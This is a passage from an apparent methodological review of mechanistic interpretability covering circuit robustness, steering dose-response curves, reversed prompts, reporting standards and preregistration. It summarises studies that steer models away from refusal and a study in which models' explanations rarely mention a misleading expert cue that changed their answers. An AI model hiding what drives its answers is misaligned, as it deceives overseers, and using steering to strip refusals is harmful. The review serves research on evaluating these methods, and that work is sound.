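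The practical warning is sound, and the example shows that such a failure can happen, though not how often. The argument for impossibility has a gap, because unlimited templates don't require unlimited circuits. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement prompts formed only two main groups. If new templates kept falling into those groups, two circuits might cover the task.

Researchers could test this by drawing new templates at random from a defined population, such as verb-agreement sentences in news articles, and counting how many need a new circuit. If none of 60 did, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of templates in that population would. That estimate wouldn't apply to sentences designed to break the circuit. If the number of circuits kept growing with the number of templates, Wu's conclusion would have much better support.

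The argument also treats a different set of connections as a different circuit for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can transfer well even when many of their connections differ, so some of Wu's template-specific circuits may be interchangeable too, though only swapping them could settle that. A description in terms of heads and their roles may cover more templates than a list of connections. When Nainani and colleagues extended the published Mary and John circuit to sentences that repeat both names, they had to add connections but no new heads.

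Wu and colleagues tested one possible remedy, which was to train models with most of their weights set to zero, hoping this would push each model towards one circuit for all templates. On two Python tasks, one of which was closing a string with the right quotation mark, circuits from different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But circuits from different tasks also overlapped more, by a similar amount, so the models may just have been reusing a smaller number of parts. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

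They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make claims about circuits more precise, but it would also make it true by definition that one circuit handles the whole task. The definition would be useful for prediction only if researchers could tell from a new prompt which circuit the model will use, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet.

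## Varying strength and prompts together

A researcher who sweeps an intervention's strength on one set of prompts but tests other prompts at a single strength can misjudge its effect on the others. If the effect is half as large on a new kind of prompt, those prompts may need a stronger intervention, or no strength may produce the full effect. Some prompts may also respond in the opposite direction, and a stronger intervention can then move them further the wrong way. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to test several strengths on every kind of prompt.

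### Potency and efficacy

In pharmacology, a drug's potency depends on the dose it takes to produce a given effect, and its efficacy is the largest effect that any dose can produce. Pharmacologists often measure potency by the EC50, the dose that produces half of the drug's largest effect. A lower EC50 means a higher potency. For an intervention on a network, the strength α takes the place of the dose.

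A simple curve contains both quantities:

effect = Emax·α / (α + K)

Emax is the efficacy. K is the EC50, because the effect at α = K is half of Emax. Suppose a reference family of prompts has Emax = 1 and K = 2, and a second family shows an effect of 0.25 at α = 2. Two different curves fit that result:

| Prompt family | α = 2 | α = 6 | α = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (Emax 1, K 2) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
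| Second family, if efficacy is lower (Emax 0.5, K 2) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| Second family, if potency is lower (Emax 1, K 6) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A test at α = 2 alone would suggest that the intervention works half as well on the second family. If efficacy is lower, the effect is half the reference at every strength, but if potency is lower, it rises from a third of the reference at very small strengths toward the full effect at large ones.

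Real curves can plateau or fall again at high strengths, so a fitted Emax may correspond to strengths at which the model's output has already broken down. The useful measure of efficacy is then the largest effect the intervention reaches while the output is still coherent.

### Moving from chat to agents

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applies this distinction to deployment. Developers usually calibrate a steering vector on single chat messages. They may then use the model as an agent, whose prompt also contains format instructions, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier steps. An earlier study by Pinto had summarised the change with a gain:

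T = effect in the agent setting / effect in chat

It measured T at one strength and treated the result as a property of the model, describing some models as amplifying steering in the agent setting and others as weakening it.

For the new study, Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, at a range of strengths in both settings, with 200 prompts for each combination of model and direction. An S-shaped curve fitted to each setting gave a midpoint, the strength at which the response is halfway between its two ends. The estimator is the difference between midpoints:

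dEC50 = midpoint in the agent setting − midpoint in chat

A positive value means that the agent setting needs a stronger push.

The gain depended on the strength. In all five combinations that Pinto could score, T was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, and for Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal it ranged from 10.05 down to 0.835. At one strength each, these two models had nearly equal gains of 1.002 and 1.040, with overlapping intervals, even though the midpoint had risen in Llama and fallen in Qwen.

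| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent setting | Agent / chat | 95% interval for dEC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, towards refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, towards refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, towards refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
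| Gemma-3-12B, towards refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −945 to −806 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | −15.8 to −4.6 |

Each model has its own unit of strength, so only the ratios are comparable between rows. In Gemma, for example, half of the effect in the agent setting took 62% of the strength it took in chat. A strength a developer tuned in chat would therefore be too high for the same effect in the agent setting.

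A change in potency explains these differences better than a simple change in efficacy. In all five combinations that Pinto compared, shifting the chat curve along the strength axis matched the agent curve better than scaling its height did. When Pinto left out strengths too high to be trustworthy, the advantage was clear in only three. The match was also imperfect, since in three of the five combinations the size of the shift depended on the response level at which Pinto measured it.

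The highest points of the fitted curves differed by at most 0.013 between settings, but Pinto doesn't conclude from this that efficacy was equal. When steering removes refusal, the curve ends where no refusal is left, so its endpoint doesn't show how much refusal there was to remove. For OLMo, the endpoints were identical, but a separate measure of the achievable effect differed by 0.178.

The table leaves out two combinations that failed Pinto's checks. In one, which steered OLMo towards refusal, the agent response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 but fell to about zero at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve followed this fall and gave a shift of +20.4. Using the strength at which the response first crossed 0.5 gave a shift of −3.6 instead. A fitted midpoint is therefore worth comparing with the raw curve.

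Without that result, only Llama provides evidence that the shift can be positive, and Llama's interval includes zero (−0.03 to 1.59) if the fit uses only strengths below the limit. The finding that T changes with strength is more secure, because it holds without Llama.

Neither of two ways to predict the shift without measuring it worked for every model. The residual stream was 9–14% shorter in the agent setting in all five combinations of model and direction that Pinto measured, so the same push was relatively stronger there. This should lower the midpoint in every case, which doesn't fit Llama. Pinto also had a predictor that ranked the first five combinations perfectly, but it forecast a positive shift for Gemma, where the measured shift was negative. The cause of the shift is still unknown, partly because the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt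 lacked.

### Prompts that respond in the wrong direction

Pinto's curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave very differently. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For every question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They call the slope of a straight line fitted to these points the steerability. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets this happened for almost half of the questions.

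The answer format caused some of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that "A" and "B" were each the intended answer equally often, but some vectors still worked much better when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B". A researcher who tests only one format could therefore mistake an effect on the letter for an effect on the behaviour.

They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer with the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. To compare settings, they divided the slope of a vector built in one setting by the slope of a vector built in the setting under test. As Pinto points out, a slope over a fixed range can't separate potency from efficacy. In the constructed example,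 both versions of the second family have an average slope of 0.125 between α = 0 and α = 2.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, returned to Llama-2-7B with 36 of these datasets and a strength of 1. They defined the share of reversed prompts as

reversed share = P(steered logit difference − unsteered logit difference < 0)

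The share of prompts on which the logit difference fell was about one third overall and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. A random direction should lower the logit difference on about half of the prompts, so at 50% the sign of the response is no more reliable than with a random direction.

Changing the prompts used to build the vector did not make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a given answer. The resulting vectors sometimes pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86), but all seven kinds raised the average and none was clearly best. Reliability depended more on the behaviour. Steering worked better when the activation differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed the same way across the training examples. In *Understanding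 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours.

Steering can also be reversed for a whole concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but steered the model away from it. Changing the sign of these directions corrected this and improved one steering method by up to 138%. This correction suits a direction that is reversed on nearly all prompts. If the direction is reversed on only a third of the prompts, changing its sign for all of them reverses the other two thirds.

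Steering can fail on a single prompt for several reasons. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts on which steering did not make the target the model's top prediction. In the largest group (30–90% of failures, depending on the model family), the activation started on the opposite side of the steering direction. In another group (10–35%), the prompts looked just like successes but the correct token ranked second to fifth, so somewhat stronger steering might be enough. A third group (10–27%) lay in regions where small disturbances have large, irregular effects, so extra strength is less likely to help.

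A claim about an intervention's average effect can be sound even when the effect reverses on some prompts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a geometric account in which each prompt contains a different mixture of concepts, so the effect on one prompt is hard to predict, but the effect over many prompts can be measured.

### When one strength doesn't suit every case

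The largest of these studies, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), steered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts. It tested 45 strengths for one type of vector and 18 for another, giving 1.42 million responses. A language model judged whether each response lacked the concept, failed to answer coherently, or included the concept in a coherent answer, which counted as success.

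As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell in every model. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, in both position and width, but less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no visible effect to incoherent text. Overall, only 11–23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and type of vector. Formatting concepts such as using emojis succeeded about half as often as concepts such as asking a clarifying question.

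Fan found a similar mismatch in the questionnaire study of gratitude and lack of control. Steering at the lowest strength produced less gratitude than having the model write about a grateful experience, but for lack of control it already had a larger effect than the writing task. Testing only that strength would have suggested that steering is weaker than writing for gratitude but stronger for lack of control.

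McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, show that using the same strength for every feature can distort a measured rate. They steered Llama-3.3-70B with many features and measured how often the model restarted its answer partway through. This rate peaked at intermediate strengths. It reached at most 2.7% when every feature had the same strength, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others, and 7.4% when they calibrated the strength for each feature.

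Averaging can therefore hide a strong effect. Suppose one feature has an effect of 0.8 at α = 2 and none at α = 6, while another has none at α = 2 and 0.8 at α = 6. The average effect is 0.4 at both strengths, although each feature reaches 0.8 at its best strength. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predicts that a token's probability peaks at different strengths in different contexts.

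### A grid of strengths and prompt families

A grid study measures every chosen strength on every family of prompts. For the Mary and John task, a researcher could move the three Name Movers' outputs in the corrupted run towards their clean values, with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5. Six suitable families would be:

- the original wordings with the receiver first
- the same wordings with the giver first
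- new wordings
- the original wordings with an added sentence about John
- the original wordings with an added sentence about Mary
- the original wordings with letters instead of names

With 200 prompts in each of the 30 cells, the grid takes 5 × 6 × 200 = 6,000 intervened runs. Each family reuses its own 200 prompts at all five strengths, so there are 1,200 different prompts, and running each one clean and corrupted adds 2,400 runs. Repeating the grid with random changes of equal length, as a control for general disruption, adds another 6,000.

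The strengths need to cover the part of the curve where the effect changes. Pinto required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest, and a midpoint inside the range in both settings. Only one of the 25 pairs of sweeps in the earlier study's data met this rule. A small pilot on separate prompts can show whether a family needs a wider range.

If recovery is clipped to the range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's formula gives each cell's average a 95% half-width of 0.096, which a Bonferroni correction for 30 cells widens to 0.133. This is too wide for some comparisons. In the constructed example, the two explanations for the second family predict 0.375 and 0.5 at α = 6. An observed average of 0.375 would have a corrected interval from 0.242 to 0.508, which includes 0.5. At α = 18 the predictions are 0.45 and 0.75, which are far enough apart for the same number of prompts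 to separate them.

### Testing for an interaction

Strength and prompt family interact if the effect of raising the strength depends on the family. The simplest test compares the increases between a low and a high strength:

interaction = (second family at high − second family at low) − (reference at high − reference at low)

Whether strength and prompt family interact depends on whether the researcher compares differences or ratios. Between α = 2 and α = 6, the reference family in the example and the family with lower potency both rise by 0.25, so the interaction for the lower-potency family is zero even though its K is three times as large. The family with lower efficacy rises by 0.125, so its interaction is −0.125. On a ratio scale, only the lower-potency family shows an interaction. It goes from half of the reference to two thirds, while the lower-efficacy family stays at half.

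A better approach is to fit curves to all five strengths and compare four explanations: the families share one curve, differ in Emax, differ in K, or differ in both. The best explanation should also predict results on new prompts well. To get intervals, the researcher can resample the prompts, keeping each prompt's five results together, and refit the curves each time. If the same names and objects fill both families' sentences, the matching prompts should stay together too. When the results don't follow a simple curve, the researcher can read off the strength at which each family first reaches a chosen effect, and each family's largest effect before the output degrades.

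Pairing each prompt's scores keeps these intervals narrow. With the standard deviation of 0.2 and correlation of 0.9 from the earlier paired-score example, the interaction between two independent families of 200 prompts each has a 95% half-width of about 0.018, so an interaction of −0.125 would be easy to detect.

Different steering directions are also hard to compare, because the same strength may do more damage with one direction than with another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested six strengths and compared directions at the strength where each had the same side effect on 200 neutral sentences. It repeated the comparison at a quarter of that side effect and at four times it, and fixed the rule for classifying the results in advance. The same method could compare a direction's effect across prompt families while holding the side effect equal.

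### Counting reversed prompts

Each cell should also include the share of prompts that moved in the wrong direction. An average increase of 0.4 could mean that every prompt rose by 0.4, or that two thirds rose by 1.0 and one third fell by 0.8. This share has to be calculated from the change in logit difference before clipping, because clipping recovery turns every negative value into zero.

Changes of −0.01 and −3 both count as reversals, so it helps to report how many prompts show a drop larger than a threshold chosen in advance. The random control shows how many reversals to expect from disruption alone. If 20 of 200 prompts show a reversal, the share is 10%, plus or minus about 4 points. If none do, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%.

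The sweep also shows at which strengths the reversals happen. If the effect on a prompt goes the wrong way at every strength, that prompt may need a different direction, but if it reverses only at the highest strengths, the intervention may just be too strong.

### Choosing a strength without using the test prompts

If a researcher picks the best of several strengths using the same prompts used to measure the effect, the reported effect tends to be too high. The bias is small when the choice is based on 200 prompts, but it can be large when each prompt gets its own strength. Suppose all five strengths work equally well, and a prompt's score varies randomly by 0.2 from one strength to the next. Picking the highest score for each prompt would raise the average by about 0.23.

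Tan and colleagues avoided this by splitting each dataset, using 40% of the examples to build the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and the remaining 50% to measure the effect. Researchers running a grid study can choose strengths the same way, on calibration prompts from each family. To test whether the choice carries over to a new family, they also have to keep that family out of the calibration.

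Fan and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the intervention strength. One used the strength that worked best for a concept on training prompts. Another tried every strength on each test prompt and counted a success if any worked, which gives an upper limit. Their own method predicts from the first few generated tokens which strengths are likely to work, then tries up to 20 of them until the judge accepts a response. It reached about 98% of the upper limit while generating 11% as many tokens.

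That is useful in an application that can check and discard responses, but it doesn't estimate how well any single strength works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) also adapts the strength to each prompt, based on how similar the prompt's own concept vector is to the steering vector. The test is fair only if such a rule doesn't use the correct answers to the test prompts.

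Calibrating the strength for each family can show that the intervention works on all six families when researchers have example prompts from each for tuning. To show that one setting works on all six, they need to test every family at the same strength, chosen before the test.

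## Reporting robustness and judging a report

A report needs to list the choices that define its result, including whether the researcher tuned the strength for each prompt family or used one strength throughout. Readers can't tell which the researcher did if the report leaves it out.

### What a report has to contain

Asiaee's checklist begins with the prompt distribution D, the intervention distribution Π and the score being averaged. Asiaee also asks for an interval that stays valid under repeated checking. Researchers who scan many components should either correct for multiple tests or warn readers that the intervals are optimistic. The table shows a longer checklist, completed for the six-family study of the Name Movers.

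| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Restoring heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 restores the preference for the correct name |
| Prompts | Six families of 200 prompts, how the researcher generated them, and any filter on correct answers |
| Intervention | All three heads together, at the last token |
| Replacement value | Activations from the matching clean sentence |
| Strength | α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, with the average distance moved at each |
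| Results | One curve per family, with intervals and the number of reversed prompts |
| Controls | Random changes of equal length at every strength |
| Failures | Families the model can't handle, strengths that degrade the output, and abandoned analyses |
| Fixed in advance | The main comparison, strengths, margins and rules for excluding prompts |

These entries don't show which assumptions connect the numbers to a mechanism. Lin and Liu propose that papers state whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In the example, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The researcher could test this by repeating the patch while holding later neurons in their natural range. If the effect disappeared, the researcher could claim only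 that the patch can control the output.

Kadu and colleagues also ask researchers to record the activations that each intervention produces, and to test any fitted model on interventions it wasn't fitted to. They fitted a cubic to single patches of an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover, and it predicted the four-point contrast between the two heads poorly. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction.

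The noise estimate can matter as much as the fit. In the same data, the two heads appeared to interact in 26 of the 31 runs on published pairs and in none of the 28 control runs under one noise estimate. Under five other estimates, they appeared to interact in 8 to 16 of the control runs too. Reporting only the first analysis would have made the result look like a clean detection.

### Six published standards

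Three sources offer general standards for judging circuits or mechanisms rather than measurements of one circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that tests a circuit in six ways, which they call pillars. *Criterion E5* is the robustness test in Mechanistic Validity, an online project that grades claims about mechanisms. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a mechanism only if it passes tests of necessity, sufficiency and invariance.

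| Standard | Variation in prompts | Variation in strength | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap resamples | A sweep | Average edge overlap above 0.8 |
| Asiaee | A stated distribution | Weak and strong interventions | Chosen by the researcher |
| Kadu and colleagues | Analysis by head, prompt or template | Equal ranges when comparing designs | Chosen by the researcher in advance |
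| Seth and colleagues | Altered prompts and a related task | None | None |
| Mechanistic Validity | New prompts, another model size or a held-out task | None | Correlation of at least 0.8 between prompt families |
| Long | Prompts with the same meaning in different forms | None | Calibrated on placebo circuits |

Only the first two require results at different strengths. An effect that appears in every prompt family at α = 1 but vanishes at α = 0.5 could satisfy the last three. Long limits how far a patch may move an activation but doesn't vary the distance.

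### What each standard would accept

CircuitKIT scores a circuit on six pillars: patching, ablation, stability across samples, robustness to altered prompts, comparison with random circuits of the same size, and transfer to a related task. Patching replaces everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, while ablation removes it. Seth and colleagues give no rule for combining the scores, which can disagree.

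In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit for the Mary and John task had a patching score of 1.000 and an average overlap of 0.812 across three samples. But its ablation score was 0.244, and its logit difference was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. A reader who saw only the first two figures would probably accept the circuit. Across six models and two tasks, all overlaps were between 0.80 and 0.92, so every circuit reached the level that Méloux and colleagues suggest. However, Seth and colleagues counted whole heads and MLP layers, while Méloux and colleagues counted connections and asked for at least 100 resamples. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and how the samples were drawn.

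For GPT-2 small, one search method found a circuit that scored 0.894 on patching and 1.000 on ablation. None of its 15 highest-ranked components was among the 15 known heads that Seth and colleagues used for comparison, and 12 were MLP layers. The circuit would therefore pass a test of faithfulness but not one of agreement with the published circuit. Scores also depend on the settings, and two runs of EAP-IG on this task and model in the same paper had ablation scores of 0.698 and 0.332.

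The robustness pillar can miss a circuit's failure to match the full model, because it divides the circuit's score on altered prompts by its score on the original ones without using the model's score on either. When Nainani and colleagues added two sentences about Mary to the prompts, the full model's logit difference fell by about two thirds. The published circuit would have a ratio of 1.02, which looks ideal even though the circuit no longer behaved like the model. Comparing the circuit with the model on each kind of prompt would expose the failure.

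To pass criterion E5, a claim has to hold for paraphrased prompts, a different model size and a held-out task, but a paper has to report only one of these three tests. The model-size test is also easy, because a classifier that recognises circuit components from their weights only needs a non-zero F1 score on the second model, which means correctly identifying at least one component.

The same project grades a claim by its weakest kind of evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* puts the 2022 Mary and John circuit, as originally evaluated, in the second of five tiers, "causally suggestive". The third tier requires evidence that the mechanism is sufficient and that disrupting it affects the target behaviour more than unrelated behaviours. The result must also hold when at least two of the prompt template, ablation method and random seed are varied. One ablation method is enough to establish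 sufficiency, but Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* lowers the grade if sufficiency turns out to depend on the method. A circuit tested with only one method could therefore lose its grade when tested with another.

Long's rule gives the most weight to the worst prompt family. It scores a mechanism by the share of interventions that have the predicted result:

- Ablating the mechanism lowers the target behaviour by at least a set amount.
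- Patching in an activation with a different meaning moves the output in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- Patching in an activation with the same meaning, from a prompt in another language or style, changes little.
- Patching components that carry only surface features, such as the language, also changes little.

The score has to reach the threshold in every language or style separately. A mechanism that scores 0.95 in five families and 0.60 in a sixth averages 0.89, but it fails if the threshold is 0.80. Different languages may use different components, so low overlap between their circuits doesn't by itself count against the mechanism. Long plans tests of the rule on several multilingual models, so its value in practice is still unknown.

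### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

Méloux and colleagues call their edge-overlap threshold of 0.8 tentative, and they ask for caveats rather than rejection when a circuit falls below it. Nothing in the network changes at that value. Their other results show how much overlap can depend on the settings of the search. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a range of years, changing how the search averaged scores and which replacement value it used gave two circuits with an overlap of 0.086.

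Mechanistic Validity recommends tiers over a continuous score because a figure such as 0.73 would imply too much precision. But the tiers also depend on numerical cutoffs, including 0.7 for the reliability of the measurements. The required correlation of 0.8 between effects in different prompt families can also miss a large change. If every effect is half as large in the new family, the correlation is still 1.

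A threshold is easier to defend if it comes from a comparison. Long sets the acceptance threshold using placebo circuits, which are either random or chosen to predict irrelevant features. A researcher who wants at most 5% of placebos to pass can use their scores to set the threshold. This takes a fair number of placebos, because even if none of 20 passes, the true pass rate could be as high as 14%. The placebos also have to be hard to distinguish from a real circuit, since almost any search can find a circuit that scores better than random connections.

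Some thresholds can come from the intended use. A developer who can tolerate a safeguard failing on 1% of prompts needs evidence about that failure rate, and an average recovery of 0.95 doesn't provide it. The report should give the measured value and its interval so that readers can apply a different threshold. Overlaps of 0.79 and 0.81 support nearly the same conclusion, even if the threshold falls between them.

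### What the full set of tests costs

The six-family grid takes 14,400 runs of the model, including the random control. Repeating the interventions with a second replacement value and in the opposite direction brings the total to 26,400. These runs take little compute on GPT-2 small, but a model with 70 billion parameters is about 560 times as large, and the computation per run grows roughly in proportion to model size.

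Repeating a circuit search can take longer. In CircuitKIT's test on GPT-2 small, a search with EAP-IG followed by two pillars took 87 seconds, and one with ACDC, which tests connections by removing them in turn, took 3,322 seconds. At those speeds, 100 repetitions would take 2.4 hours with EAP-IG and almost four days with ACDC. If a method averages a score over prompts, the researcher can save each connection's score on each prompt, then resample the saved scores without running the model again.

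Confirming an explanation statistically takes a minimum number of samples, even when the explanation is perfect. Asiaee compared the digit classifier with an exact copy of itself and needed 64 samples with betting intervals, or 889 with the Hoeffding sequence, to show that the two agreed at least 90% of the time. Showing at least 95% agreement took 125 and 4,172 samples, respectively.

Researchers who can't run the whole set can make a narrower claim. Testing one family at one strength takes 800 runs with the same number of prompts and a random control. That is enough to support a claim about that family and strength, and reviewers should ask for the other 29 cells only if the claim covers them.

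### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, tests and rules for success before collecting or opening the data used to test the hypotheses. It prevents a researcher from trying several strengths and presenting the best one as the original plan. Researchers can still explore, but the report has to label that work as exploratory. Kadu and colleagues set the margins for their replication after exploring earlier data but before collecting the new prompts. They also report that two other registered hypotheses failed.

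*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applied this discipline to a question about models' explanations. The models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still responded to it.

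Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that separated the possible cues, then changed the activation along it as if the cue had named another wrong option. On the scale for the effect, 1 means that the next-token prediction moved as far as it would if the cue itself had changed. Another test erased the activation's component along the direction. The protocol divided the questions into three sets, for building the method, choosing settings such as the layer, and a final test to be analysed once. A result passed if it met three conditions:

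1. The 95% interval for the effect excluded zero.
2. A control direction reproduced less than half of the effect, judged by the upper end of the 95% interval for that share.
3. The whole 95% interval for the control's own effect lay between −0.10 and +0.10.

The two controls were a random direction matched to the natural spread of the activations and a direction fitted by the same procedure with scrambled cue labels. In the strongest case among the first three models, the real direction clearly beat the random one for all three seeds, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of the real direction's effect. With only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to the cue.

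A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed the activations by different amounts, and changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the answer being explained. Eftekharizadeh kept the rule and reported the pass with both problems. Changing the rule after seeing the result would have made the rule depend on that result.

The third condition uses an equivalence margin, a range of effects that the researcher has decided in advance to treat as practically zero. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a small or noisy study can easily produce one. Suppose a researcher compares recovery in two prompt families with a margin of ±0.05:

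| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.03 | Practically equal |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| −0.04 to 0.12 | Unresolved |

The margin has to suit the size of the effects. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.000116, so a margin of 0.10 was more than 800 times as large. The control directions met the third condition in every test on that model, but with effects this small they were almost certain to meet it.

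The explanation the model writes is a much coarser measure than its next-token prediction. Eftekharizadeh had the models always choose the token with the highest logit, so if an intervention narrows the gap between the top two tokens from 0.8 to 0.3, the text stays the same and the measured effect is zero. The protocol therefore uses the next-token prediction to test for equivalence and doesn't count unchanged text as evidence of it. It also forbids raising the strength until the text changes, because that would be a search for a positive result. A sweep avoids this problem if the researcher fixes the strengths beforehand and reports all of them.

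### One result written twice

The results below are a made-up example for the study of the Name Movers. The intervals account for all 30 cells of the grid. In this example, random changes of equal length restored at most 3% at either strength shown.

| Family | Recovery at α = 0.5 | Recovery at α = 1 (95% interval) | Reversed prompts at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver first | 0.46 | 0.93 (0.89–0.97) | 0 of 200 |
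| Giver first | 0.47 | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 0 of 200 |
| New wordings | 0.42 | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 1 of 200 |
| Added sentence about John | 0.45 | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 0 of 200 |
| Added sentence about Mary | 0.15 | 0.34 (0.26–0.42) | 30 of 200 |
| Letters for names | 0.29 | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) | 4 of 200 |

An overstated summary would be:

> The Name Movers are the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, robustly restoring 77% of the behaviour across six kinds of prompt.

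A bounded one would be:

In GPT-2 small, copying the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 from clean into corrupted runs restored an average of 88–95% of the logit difference in four sentence families. The average was 62% when letters replaced the names and 34% when a sentence about Mary was added. With that added sentence, patching moved the logit difference in the wrong direction on 15% of prompts.

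The 77% is an average over six families, so it depends on the mix of families, and any family close to it is there by coincidence. "Robustly" is misleading because the patch mostly fails in one family. "The circuit" is also wrong, because the Name Movers' clean activations already include the effects of earlier heads. The study never removed the heads from a clean run, so it has no evidence that they are necessary. A paper could meet Criterion E5's minimum reporting rule by giving only the result for new wordings, whereas a rule like Long's, which is based on the worst family, would draw attention to the added sentence about Mary.

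### Matching the wording to the tests

The term "sufficient" is particularly confusing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, but proposes to test this by patching the component into a corrupted run, where the rest of the network is still active. The Name Movers can pass this test without being able to produce the answer alone, so a report should specify which kind of sufficiency it means.

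Joshi and colleagues point out that calling a set of components "the mechanism" implies that the set is necessary and that no other set would do, but a successful patch shows only that changing this set shifts the output on average.

| Wording | Tests that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Affects the output" | The intervention has a larger effect than random changes of equal size |
| "Necessary" | Ablation lowers the behaviour more than ablating random sets of the same size, under two replacement values |
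| "Sufficient to restore" | Clean activations bring the behaviour back in a corrupted run, and donors without the named information don't |
| "Sufficient on its own" | The behaviour continues when everything outside the set is ablated, under two replacement values |
| "A circuit for" | The tests for "necessary" and "sufficient on its own", with per-prompt agreement between circuit and model |
| "The circuit for" | The tests for "a circuit for", on new prompt families, and a search that finds no different circuit that does as well |
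| "Specific to" | Ablation harms the named behaviour much more than unrelated ones |
| "Robust" | Results for every named family at every named strength, including the worst |
| "Has no effect" | The whole interval lies inside a margin fixed in advance, and a known intervention works in the same setup |
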